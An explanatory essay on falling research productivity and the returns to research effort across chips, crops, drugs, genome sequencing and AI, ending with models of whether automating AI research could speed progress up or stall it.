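Research productivity has fallen across the whole US economy, not just within individual technologies. Bloom and colleagues measured this by comparing research effort with growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that more workers and more capital can't explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, US research effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth slowed by a little less than half, so research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. When older technologies run out of easy improvements, new ones could keep the economy's research productive, as electricity did after steam, but by this measure they did not make up for the decline.

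### Calculating the returns to research effort

We can measure how well a field responds to more research by its returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. A fall in research productivity doesn't show how large r is.

To derive it, let A be the level of output, such as transistors per chip, and S the research effort. Bloom and colleagues propose that

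growth rate of A = a × S / A^β

where a is a constant and β is their measure of how quickly further progress gets harder.

If growth is steady, the right-hand side must stay constant, so S has to grow as fast as A^β. A^β grows β times as fast as A, which means that

growth of effort = β × growth of output

and therefore

r = 1 / β = growth of output / growth of effort

If A started small, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies A by 2^r, where r is this same ratio. The growth rate of A is its yearly increase divided by A, so multiplying both sides of the first equation by A^β and adding up over the years shows that A^β is proportional to all the research done so far. A is therefore proportional to that total raised to the power r.

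For chips, the transistor count grew 35% a year and research effort grew 6.8%, so r, the ratio of the two, is about 5. Each doubling of cumulative research produced about five doublings of the transistor count, or roughly a 32-fold gain.

The table gives r for the other cases, calculated as 1 / β from the values Bloom and colleagues report. The crop figures count only research on seeds.

| Field | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity per year | β | r |
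|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed companies' sales, three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 11-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

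Medicine is missing because r depends on percentage growth, which depends heavily on the measure of health. For a life expectancy of 75, a gain of 1.8 years per decade is about 0.24% a year. Life expectancy at age 65 has risen by 0.9 years per decade, but from a base of about 17 years, which is 0.5% a year. The second measure would therefore give an r about twice as high for the same medical progress.

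Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call dividing output growth by effort growth the "naive" method and recommend it only for rough estimates. It works best when output and effort both grow exponentially. The method gives an r of 0.18 instead of 0.14 for corn yields, which didn't grow steadily, and 0.35 instead of 0.29 for the US economy. These differences are small compared with the gap between chips and everything else.

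### Why the 18-fold fall doesn't make chips a hard field

In a field that grows steadily, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises. If the chip industry had expanded its research more slowly, its research productivity would have fallen more slowly, but transistor counts would also have grown more slowly.

The fall in research productivity can be misleading on its own, as chips and corn show. Chipmakers increased their research effort 18-fold and got more than 21 doublings of the transistor count, while seed researchers increased theirs 23-fold and corn yields less than doubled. Each doubling of the transistor count makes the next one take about 15% more effort. For corn, with a β of 7.2, a doubling of yields would make the next one take nearly 150 times as much.

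If a field stopped increasing its research effort, the formula implies that its growth rate would fall to half its initial value after 1 / (β × initial growth rate) years. That is about 14 years for chips and 20 years for the US economy. But chips would have 32 times as many transistors after those 14 years, while the economy's TFP would have risen by only 23% after its 20 years.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies invested so heavily in chip research because computers are useful in almost every industry. Demand for better chips grew so quickly that the research was worth paying for even as each researcher produced less and less.

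The high r for chips is also fairly robust. It ranges from about 7 with the narrowest measure of effort to 2.6 with Intel's spending alone. Measuring transistors by length instead of number would halve these values, but the lowest, 1.3, would still be higher than the r for any other field in the table.

### Is "harder" the right word?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, objected that the 18-fold figure compares percentage growth in transistors with the absolute number of researchers. He argued that if both were percentages, or both absolute numbers, research productivity would not seem to have fallen. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, replied that discoveries naturally produce percentage gains. A material that makes transistors 5% smaller lets a company fit about 5% more on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million.

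In *Must-Read*, the economist DeLong (2017) found it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. An early draft of the paper had put the rise in chip research at 25-fold. DeLong calculated that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and was not surprised that it took 25 times as many researchers to add another 32 million times the original density.

Alexander argued that we should expect exponentially rising research effort to produce steady growth. If economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, the US economy would now be growing by about 50% a year. He thinks the best explanation is that researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

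Both objections are about what counts as a surprise. They weaken the claim that research is failing, but they don't affect r, which compares percentage growth in output with percentage growth in effort, as Alexander wanted.

### Does the output measure decide the answer?

A more serious problem is that some improvements may not come as percentages. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out that a better circuit design might cut every transistor's area by 10%, while a thinner coating might remove a fixed width from each side. These two kinds of idea affect the transistor count differently, and the count alone can't show which kind researchers were finding. If progress is measured by the number of transistors added rather than by percentage growth, the fall in chip research productivity becomes an enormous rise.

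Guzey and colleagues also object that Bloom and colleagues chose the unit to fit each field's history. Life expectancy rose in a straight line, so Bloom and colleagues counted the years added. Crop yields also rose in a straight line, but there they counted percentage gains. If the unit makes past progress look steady, research productivity will always fall when the number of researchers rises. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold if ideas add a percentage to life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold if each further year of life takes many more ideas than the last.

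TFP is a particularly poor measure of new ideas. In the United States it fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while transistor counts rose 38-fold, crop yields rose 16% and life expectancy rose 2.6 years. It also misses much of the value of free products. Wikipedia adds almost nothing to measured economic output, although it has far more readers than the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose sales were counted.

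Bloom and colleagues reply that measurement errors would have to be enormous to change their conclusion. Research effort has been doubling every 10 to 15 years, so for research productivity to hold steady, the true growth rate would have to double just as often. Undercounting growth by a constant percentage point each year would be far too small an error to make up the difference.

That is a good answer to the complaint about free products, unless their unmeasured value has been growing at an ever faster rate. No measurement can settle whether to count gains in percentages or fixed amounts. The figures for chips and crops are more reliable than those for the whole economy, since transistors and bushels are easy to count. The figures for medicine depend most on the choice of unit.

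### Did the extra researchers work on the same problem?

Some of the measured effort went to other goals. Guzey and colleagues started from the 8-fold estimate for chips and showed how a few assumptions could eliminate the fall in research productivity. If half of the semiconductor research in 2014 concerned products such as solar cells and sensors, relevant effort rose only 4-fold. If the most talented engineers had also left for software, making the average chip researcher a quarter as productive, effective effort did not rise at all. They call this a hypothetical exercise and think it very unlikely that chip research stayed as productive as in 1971.

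Nintil, a blog about science and technology, measured research effort only at TSMC, which manufactures chips but doesn't design them, and at the companies that supply chipmaking equipment. This leaves out most research on chip design, including work on saving power. Effort still rose 8.1-fold between 1995 and 2015. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they would have doubled ten times over that period while effort doubled about three times, so r would be about 3.3. That is lower than 5 but still far higher than the figure for crops.

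Nintil also asked whether Intel had become worse at research. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while spending at its rival AMD rose 2.4-fold. AMD later improved its processors much faster than Intel did, but it may have benefited from methods that Intel developed first.

Duplicated work could also explain some of the fall in research productivity. When Bloom and colleagues allow for it, the yearly fall shrinks from 6.8% to 5.1% for chips, and becomes a slight rise for cancer research measured by all publications. Duplication doesn't change r when growth is steady, because the ratio of output growth to effort growth stays the same. It only changes how much of the extra effort we attribute to duplication and how much to the problem getting harder.

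Bloom and colleagues could also study only fields where they could match research spending to results. Erdil and colleagues note that Bloom's team gave up on studying the falling price of light because it depended on research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things. Fields that benefit from many kinds of outside research are therefore probably underrepresented. Erdil and colleagues also found that measured research effort often did little to improve their predictions of progress, so it is unclear how much of the progress that effort caused.

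### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to profit from?

Falling research productivity could mean that researchers find fewer ideas, or that each idea adds less to the economy. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) separated the two by tracking the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that patents per unit of research had risen. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in output per worker had stayed fairly steady, but growth unrelated to patents had declined. The paper's 2025 version also found little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents.

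If they are right, much of the economy's slowdown has causes outside research. A writer in the magazine Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* concludes that adding a huge number of artificial researchers may raise growth less than people expect if something other than research is holding growth back.

However, patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Changes in patent law can lead companies to file more patents without changing their research, and earlier studies found that patents per research dollar were falling. The new results mainly challenge the figures for companies and the whole economy. They have little bearing on the figures for chips or corn, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology directly rather than its effect on sales or incomes.

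### The burden of knowledge

Research might get harder partly because people have to learn more before they can add anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. In work that Bloom and colleagues summarise, he found that inventors were receiving their first patent at older ages and that research teams had grown. Apparently, people need longer training to reach the edge of what is known, and each covers a smaller part of it.

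Longer training alone can't explain much of the fall. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of a 40-year career. Larger teams could matter more, because a project that once needed one inventor may now need several specialists, who also spend time explaining their work to each other.

Better tools help offset this burden. Nintil points out that a modern particle collider is far more complicated than Marie Curie's laboratory, but its builders have computers and materials that she lacked. It isn't obvious why the difficulty of research should grow faster than researchers' ability to handle it, and Nintil says it has no good explanation.

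The burden of knowledge comes partly from the limits of human researchers. Each new scientist has to learn a field from the beginning and has only one career to use what they learn. Researchers who could copy what others had learned would avoid much of that burden, even if the remaining problems were just as difficult.

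## Does investment cause progress, or follow it?

Any estimate of the returns to research assumes that research causes progress, but progress may also attract funding. Chip companies could afford 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 partly because better chips sold well. If investors and governments fund fields that are already improving quickly, those fields will have big budgets even where the extra money achieves little.

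Scholars have disagreed for decades about what drives technology. Basnet and Magee recount that early studies credited customers' needs, but that Mowery and Rosenberg re-examined those studies in 1979 and found a strong role for scientific discoveries. In 1982 Dosi argued that the two were equally important. The answer could help a government that wants cheaper solar power, for example, decide whether to pay for more panels, pay for more research, or wait.

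### Wright's law and Moore's law

Wright's law is named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who reported in 1936 that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of making an aeroplane by about 20%. In the general form of Moore's law that economists use, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however much anyone produces. Subsidising production will therefore make a technology cheaper sooner if Wright's law describes the true cause, but not if Moore's law does.

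The two laws are very hard to tell apart. Suppose that cost falls exponentially with time, as Moore's law predicts:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here B is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline. Suppose also that cumulative production, x, grows exponentially at a rate g from a starting level A:

x = A × e^(gt)

The second equation gives t = ln(x / A) / g. Putting this into the first gives

cost = B × (x / A)^(−m/g)

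This is Wright's law, with an exponent of m/g. If production doubles every three years and cost halves every nine, m/g is 1/3, and each doubling of production comes with a 21% fall in cost. Moore's law, in which cost depends on time, and Wright's law, in which it depends on production, both fit this record perfectly. Their predictions differ only if production changes pace. If production began doubling every 18 months, cost would halve every four and a half years under Wright's law but still every nine under Moore's law.

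Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and other proposed laws on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They fitted each law to data from before a given year, then compared its forecasts of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's was nearly as accurate. The difference between them at long horizons was borderline statistically significant. A law based only on yearly production did worse at short horizons, which suggests that accumulated experience matters beyond the savings from large-scale production.

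Wright's law had some advantage in this test because its forecasts used the amount that companies had actually produced by the later date, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The choice of law also made little difference, since accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Moore's law and Wright's law nearly tied for a reason Devendra Sahal had proposed in 1979, which is that the two are equivalent when costs fall exponentially and cumulative production grows exponentially. Production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured exponents for Wright's law were close to m/g, the rate at which costs fell divided by the rate at which production grew. Nagy and colleagues note that their database had too few cases of non-exponential production growth to separate the two laws.

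### When falling prices create the experience

Cause can also run backwards along an experience curve. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so cumulative production rises because the cost fell. The economist William Nordhaus showed in 2014 how far this can mislead. In his model, the exponent that a researcher would measure is

(a + b × d) / (a × ε + d)

where a is the yearly fall in cost from causes unrelated to production, b is the true effect of experience, d is the yearly growth in demand for reasons other than price, and ε is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

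Suppose experience has no effect on cost, so b is 0, and cost falls by 5% a year for other reasons. If ε is 1, the falling cost raises demand by 5% a year, and if demand also grows by 10% a year independently of cost, production grows by 15% a year. The measured exponent is then 5/15, or 1/3. A researcher would see cost fall by 21% with each doubling of production, almost exactly what Wright found, even though experience had no effect.

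### Production in the Second World War

Testing whether investment causes progress or follows it requires a case in which demand changed for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses US military production as such a case. US defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and the military placed orders according to battlefield needs. In 1943 a War Department review board wrote that "the criterion is not low costs but victory".

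Output also rose and fell too abruptly to look like steady exponential growth. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was producing 400 a month by September, but output had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even so, which fits Wright's law, because cumulative production rises even when monthly production drops.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of records and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with the passage of time.

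| Record | Average fall per month | Fall with each doubling of experience | Share of the fall credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle (152 series) | 6.6% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices, by branch of the War Department | 0.8% | 7% | 46% |

They conclude that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. If that is right, large government orders should make costs fall faster, but by less than an ordinary experience curve would predict.

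The contract prices are the weakest of the three records. When the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was wide. They also left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods, where prices rose. The estimates for all three records depend on assumptions about how much each industry had produced before the war, but the share credited to time stayed below about 70% under a wide range of these assumptions.

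"Experience" here covers anything that grows with production, including research and new machinery. An earlier study of the Liberty cargo ships found that extra equipment explained most of the gain that economists had credited to workers' learning. The distinction matters less for whether investment causes progress, since the orders paid for the equipment too. The split may even understate the effect of wartime spending, because the time trend for labour hours was over 25% a year. That is far too fast for ordinary peacetime progress, so part of it probably also came from the war effort.

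However, factories were mostly mass-producing fixed designs. The war therefore shows that demand can make a known product cheaper, but not that money can produce an invention.

### Progress before anything is for sale

Some technologies improve before there is any production to learn from. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly while nobody was selling them. They traced the gains to research that created new materials, changed how the products were made, and made their features smaller. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that most of the rapid improvements came from new materials.

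These cases show that progress doesn't require production experience. It may still require investment, since somebody had to pay for the laboratories. Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, so their study can't show how often research money fails to produce progress.

### Grants for the $1,000 genome

DNA sequencing supports the view that investment causes progress, because the funding came before the sharp fall in price. In October 2004, when sequencing 3 billion bases still cost at least $10 million, NHGRI (2004) announced more than $38 million in grants for cheaper methods. Eleven teams would aim for a $100,000 genome within five years, and seven would work on the longer-term goal of a $1,000 genome. The largest recipient, 454 Life Sciences, got $7 million to scale up a method that reads DNA while an enzyme copies it.

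A year later 454 announced that it had sequenced a bacterial genome this way. Bio-IT World's *NIH Announces Last Round of Advanced DNA Sequencing Grants* (2014) describes the method as the foundation for the steep fall in costs between 2007 and 2011. According to NHGRI, the cost fell below $100,000 in 2009, on schedule, and was under $40,000 by 2010. The programme ended in 2014, the year Illumina announced a $1,000 genome.

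Sequencing costs had already fallen more than 100-fold in the decade before the grants, though, largely because of tools developed for the Human Genome Project, which was itself mostly publicly funded. At that pace, a $10 million genome would have come down to $100,000 in 2014, five years later than it did.

There is also evidence that the problem was already close to being solved when the money arrived. Jeffery Schloss, who ran the programme, said when it opened that "the science is ready", according to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*. 454 already had its method and wanted to expand it. The machines that came to dominate the market descended from those of Solexa, a British company that Illumina bought in 2007. Solexa did not win a grant in 2004, although two university teams that did were working on related chemistry.

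Greenleaf and Sidow (2014), in *The future of sequencing*, credit NHGRI with seeding much of the progress. If they are right, sequencing would have stayed closer to its old trend without the grants. If the grants only followed the science, private companies would have launched similar machines at about the same time without them. Given Solexa's success, the break from that trend would probably have come anyway, but perhaps a few years later and with fewer competing methods. NHGRI's influence also extended beyond the grants, because it paid for many of the large sequencing centres that bought the new machines.

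### Drug companies kept spending

Drug research fits neither explanation well. If approvals had risen in proportion to spending after 1950, companies would have been launching a few thousand new drugs a year by 2010, instead of 20 to 30.

Investment follows expected profit, which can move independently of technical progress for a long time. Investors were still funding drug development in 2010, even though each new drug had become more expensive to find, because a successful one could still earn a great deal.

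The record also doesn't show that the extra spending was useless. The spending may have kept drug approvals steady as each one became more expensive. With 1950s budgets and modern trial requirements, companies might have launched almost no new drugs. A chart of approvals per dollar would look much the same whether or not the spending helped.

### Was AI starved of money or of computing power?

AI funding has collapsed twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the council soon withdrew support from most university groups. The US defence research agency, the main American funder, also cut back in the 1970s. Funding returned in the early 1980s for expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written rules. The systems were expensive to maintain, the market for the specialised computers that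 ran them collapsed in 1987, and the defence agency cut its AI spending again.

Both cuts came after disappointing results, so at first funding followed progress. It is less clear whether the cuts then slowed the field. Research on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI, advanced during the second slump. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a network to read handwritten digits, using the same basic design that transformed image recognition in 2012.

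People who think AI was starved of resources point mainly to computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that computers were millions of times too weak for intelligence, and compared AI without enough computing power to an aircraft without enough horsepower. Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods able to use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a subject.

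Larger AI budgets could have done little about this shortage. In the 1970s the cost of computation halved every 1.9 years, so ten times the money in 1973 would have bought only as much computation as the original budget could buy about six years later. From 1980 the cost halved every 1.1 years, so even a thousandfold increase in 1973 would have bought only what the original budget could buy by about 1987. The computing power that AI needed came mostly from industries unrelated to AI, including video games.

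More researchers might have helped in other ways. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, later gave four reasons why the networks had disappointed in the 1980s. Computers were millions of times too slow, sets of labelled examples were thousands of times too small, and researchers had chosen poor starting values for the networks and the wrong mathematical function inside them. Better-funded researchers could have fixed the last two problems sooner and collected more examples, but they would still have had to wait for faster computers.

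The argument that investment followed progress in AI rests largely on what happened in 2012. That year Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it in under a week on two graphics cards sold for video games. Google bought their company within months, and other large technology companies soon began competing for researchers. That a university team could do this with two graphics cards suggests the breakthrough did not require a large AI budget.

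The result did depend on money other people had spent on graphics chips and on labelling the contest's images. So the evidence supports Moravec's view that AI lacked computing power more than it supports the idea that larger AI budgets would have solved the problem decades earlier.

### The spending surge since 2012

After 2012, money began to cause progress much more directly. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that pretraining loss fell smoothly and predictably as compute increased. This was better evidence of causation than an experience curve, because the researchers set the amount of compute themselves. Companies could now estimate the loss a larger training run would reach before paying for it.

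Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta together spent around $10 billion on buildings and equipment in 2012 and roughly $400 billion in 2025. Early in 2026, they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year. These totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but data centres for AI account for most of the recent rise. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in spending on data centres, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a bet that computing power will remain important.

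AI would almost certainly have improved far more slowly after 2012 if budgets had stayed flat. At a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, training compute rises more than a millionfold in ten years. With a fixed budget, and chip performance per dollar improving at the recent rate of 49% a year, it would have risen about 50-fold. Better methods could have made up part of the difference, but some of the largest known efficiency gains appear only at large scale.

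AI's success also kept attracting investment. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, which gave investors a reason to pay for more data centres. Progress and investment have each caused the other, so a chart of both rising can't show how much each contributed to the other.

Total spending is also a poor guide to how much extra research it buys. Erdil and colleagues warn that when a field already uses a lot of resources, doubling the budget may not double the real research input, because buyers push up prices. AI companies face this problem because they compete for the same chips and the same few experienced researchers. Much of the new capacity serves customers instead of research, and a data centre still under construction in 2026 can't have contributed to progress in 2025.

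## Will AI research speed up or stall as AI takes it over?

The few experienced researchers that AI companies compete for increasingly hand their work to AI systems. At Anthropic, AI wrote a few per cent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

If AI could do all of the research, each improvement would make it better at research, so it might find the next improvement sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that this would cause an "intelligence explosion". But each improvement might take so much more research than the last that progress slows down anyway. People on both sides of this dispute cite how fast other technologies have improved.

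### Arguments from past rates

In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated how much computing speed a dollar bought over the twentieth century. By his figures, that amount doubled every three years before 1950, every two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and every year by 2000. Kurzweil attributed the acceleration to people using each generation of technology to build the next. He believed that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000.

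Nordhaus's data also show that progress in computing accelerated, but the acceleration didn't last. Nobody has a measure of overall progress that could test the larger claim.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in 2011 with *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They argued that fast chips are not enough without software to match, and that writing it would first require a detailed understanding of the human mind. Scientists who study natural systems need more and more specialised knowledge for each step forward, which Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake".

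Kurzweil answered with the example of a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of 43,000 in that speedup. The example was unusually favourable. Koch and colleagues found that linear programming software became only about nine times faster over the next two decades.

The complexity brake resembles the falling research productivity that Bloom and colleagues later measured in almost every field they studied. Allen and Greaves applied it less successfully to AI, since language models improved enormously without anyone first working out how the mind works. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AI research is probably getting harder too, but that this will be "perhaps only a minor friction", because companies can add computers much faster than they can train people.

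Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pointed out that chips had improved for decades while the brains of the people designing them stayed the same. In a 1996 essay, he imagined designers who run on their own chips. If each doubling in chip speed takes two years of work at the designers' own pace, the first takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months. If this pattern continues, the speed becomes infinite after four years.

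This simple version leaves out the 18-fold rise in research effort behind Moore's law, but including it changes the result little. Chips gained about five doublings for each doubling of cumulative research. At that rate, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before, and the series would end after 4.7 years instead of four. A more serious problem is that a chip factory takes years to build, no matter how fast its designers think.

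The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, agreed that machines could greatly speed up growth, and thought the world economy might come to double every few weeks or months. But he doubted that a single AI project could get far ahead of everyone else. He argued that most progress is the sum of many small gains by many people, and that big insights are rare.

Chess programs and planning software fit Hanson's description fairly well. AI research fits it less well. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to two advances, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Even if progress came mostly from small gains, it could still speed up, because a large number of AIs doing research could find those gains faster than people do.

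The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that science already improves itself, because discoveries give scientists better tools. The number of scientists and their computing power have both grown exponentially. Yet in his view physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and the main measures of medical progress have improved linearly. Chollet attributed this to harder problems, the difficulty of coordinating large fields, and specialisation.

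Life expectancy, weather forecasts and chess ratings all support Chollet, but whether progress looks linear depends on the unit.

### Counting AI in researchers

AI can do research, so the number of human researchers it could replace is a natural measure of its output, one that transistors and genomes lack.

Chan and colleagues roughly estimate this number. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers.

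The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that AI systems are as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than current systems do. Current systems aren't that good. For instance, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

The returns to research effort, r, depend on the unit used to measure output. For AI, output should count as doubled when the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers. Halving the computation needed to run a model is one such doubling, because the same chips can then run twice as many copies.

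### Why r = 1 is the threshold

Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and each doubling of output doubles the AI workforce. If r is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last. The doubled workforce finishes it in the same time, so progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Progress slows down if r is below 1, because the work grows faster than the workforce, and speeds up if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the work.

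The effort needed for each doubling is 2^(1/r) times the effort for the one before. Dividing by the doubled workforce gives

time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works through a loop in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The table compares this loop with one whose r is 1.5, and gives workforce and research relative to the first doubling.

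| Doubling | AI workforce | Research needed, r = 0.7 | Days, r = 0.7 | Research needed, r = 1.5 | Days, r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| 2nd | 2 | 2.7 | 41 | 1.6 | 24 |
| 3rd | 4 | 7.2 | 55 | 2.5 | 19 |
| 4th | 8 | 19.5 | 74 | 4 | 15 |
| 5th | 16 | 52.5 | 100 | 6.3 | 12 |

Research gets harder in both loops. With an r of 0.7, the second doubling takes 2.7 times as much research as the first, so a workforce twice as large needs 35% longer to complete it. With an r of 1.5, the second doubling takes only 1.6 times as much research, so the larger workforce completes it in less time than the first took.

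Both loops make AI 32 times as productive, the first in 300 days and the second in 100. The second loop would then fit infinitely many doublings into the next seven weeks, which is impossible. There must be some limit to what software can do on a fixed number of chips, though nobody knows how far away it is, and r has to fall to zero as AI approaches it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore includes a falling r in its model.

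A lot could still happen with an r below 1, as the 300-day loop shows. Technology outside AI could also advance quickly with a low r if the supply of AI researchers kept growing for other reasons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses figures that imply an r of only 0.3 for the whole economy, but still finds that if AI research effort grew fivefold a year, a decade would bring more than 300 years' worth of ordinary technological progress.

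### Estimates for software and AI

The table shows Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r for five kinds of software. The range for chess comes from the estimate's standard error, and the other ranges are 90% intervals.

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
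| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

Chess has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength. Erdil and colleagues converted its Elo gains into gains in speed, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of speed. They measured research effort by the number of test runs that Stockfish's developers completed each day. Simply dividing the growth of speed by the growth of testing would have given an r of 2.4, nearly three times their estimate.

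For each of the other areas, the researchers had only one average rate of progress, and they measured effort by counting the people who published papers. With so little data, the results depend heavily on what the researchers assumed beforehand. The figure for SAT solvers is especially weak because it assumes that the software doubled in speed every two years. The researchers inferred that rate from Fichte and colleagues' finding that software progress was at least as important as hardware progress, and from the assumption that hardware followed Moore's law.

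Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method in 2025 to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Only the 90% interval for language models (1.1 to 3.2) is entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use these estimates to project what full automation would do. The average estimate across the three fields implies that each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

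That timetable also depends on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. The averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. More duplication would delay it further, but progress would still accelerate as long as r stayed above 1.

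### Papers and efficiency as measures

A count of authors misses people in other fields whose work proved useful. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique from computer vision. Leaving out such work distorts the estimate of r only if the missing effort grew at a different rate than the counted effort. Suppose a field's output and its number of authors both double every year, so r appears to be 1. If the effort that mattered, including outside work, doubled only every two years, the true r would be 2.

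Research effort can also be measured with figures from AI companies instead of counts of papers, but these figures are rough too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that each year staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold and the number of chips grew 3.3-fold, and that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff are weighted by one third and chips by two thirds, research effort grew about 110% a year. If training efficiency tripled each year, its growth rate was also 110%, and r was almost exactly 1. Ho's tenfold estimate would put r at 2.1, while the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models would put it at 0.4.

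All of these figures for AI, except the one for chess, measure the compute or data needed to train a model. This is the wrong kind of efficiency for estimating the size of an AI workforce, which depends directly on the compute needed to run a model. Better training methods can produce smarter models, but nobody knows how many extra researchers a smarter model is worth.

In image recognition, the efficiency of running systems and the efficiency of training them improved at about the same speed. Forethought cites OpenAI's findings that the compute needed to run a system of a given accuracy halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train one halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, Chan and colleagues cite a study that found the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.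 Some of that fall came from cheaper chips, so these figures don't measure software improvement alone.

### Would a shortage of compute stop the loop?

Researchers and their computing power grew together in the past, so the estimates can't easily separate what each contributed. If an AI workforce grew while the number of chips stayed fixed, each researcher would have less computing power for experiments, which use a lot of it. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and the rest went on final training runs.

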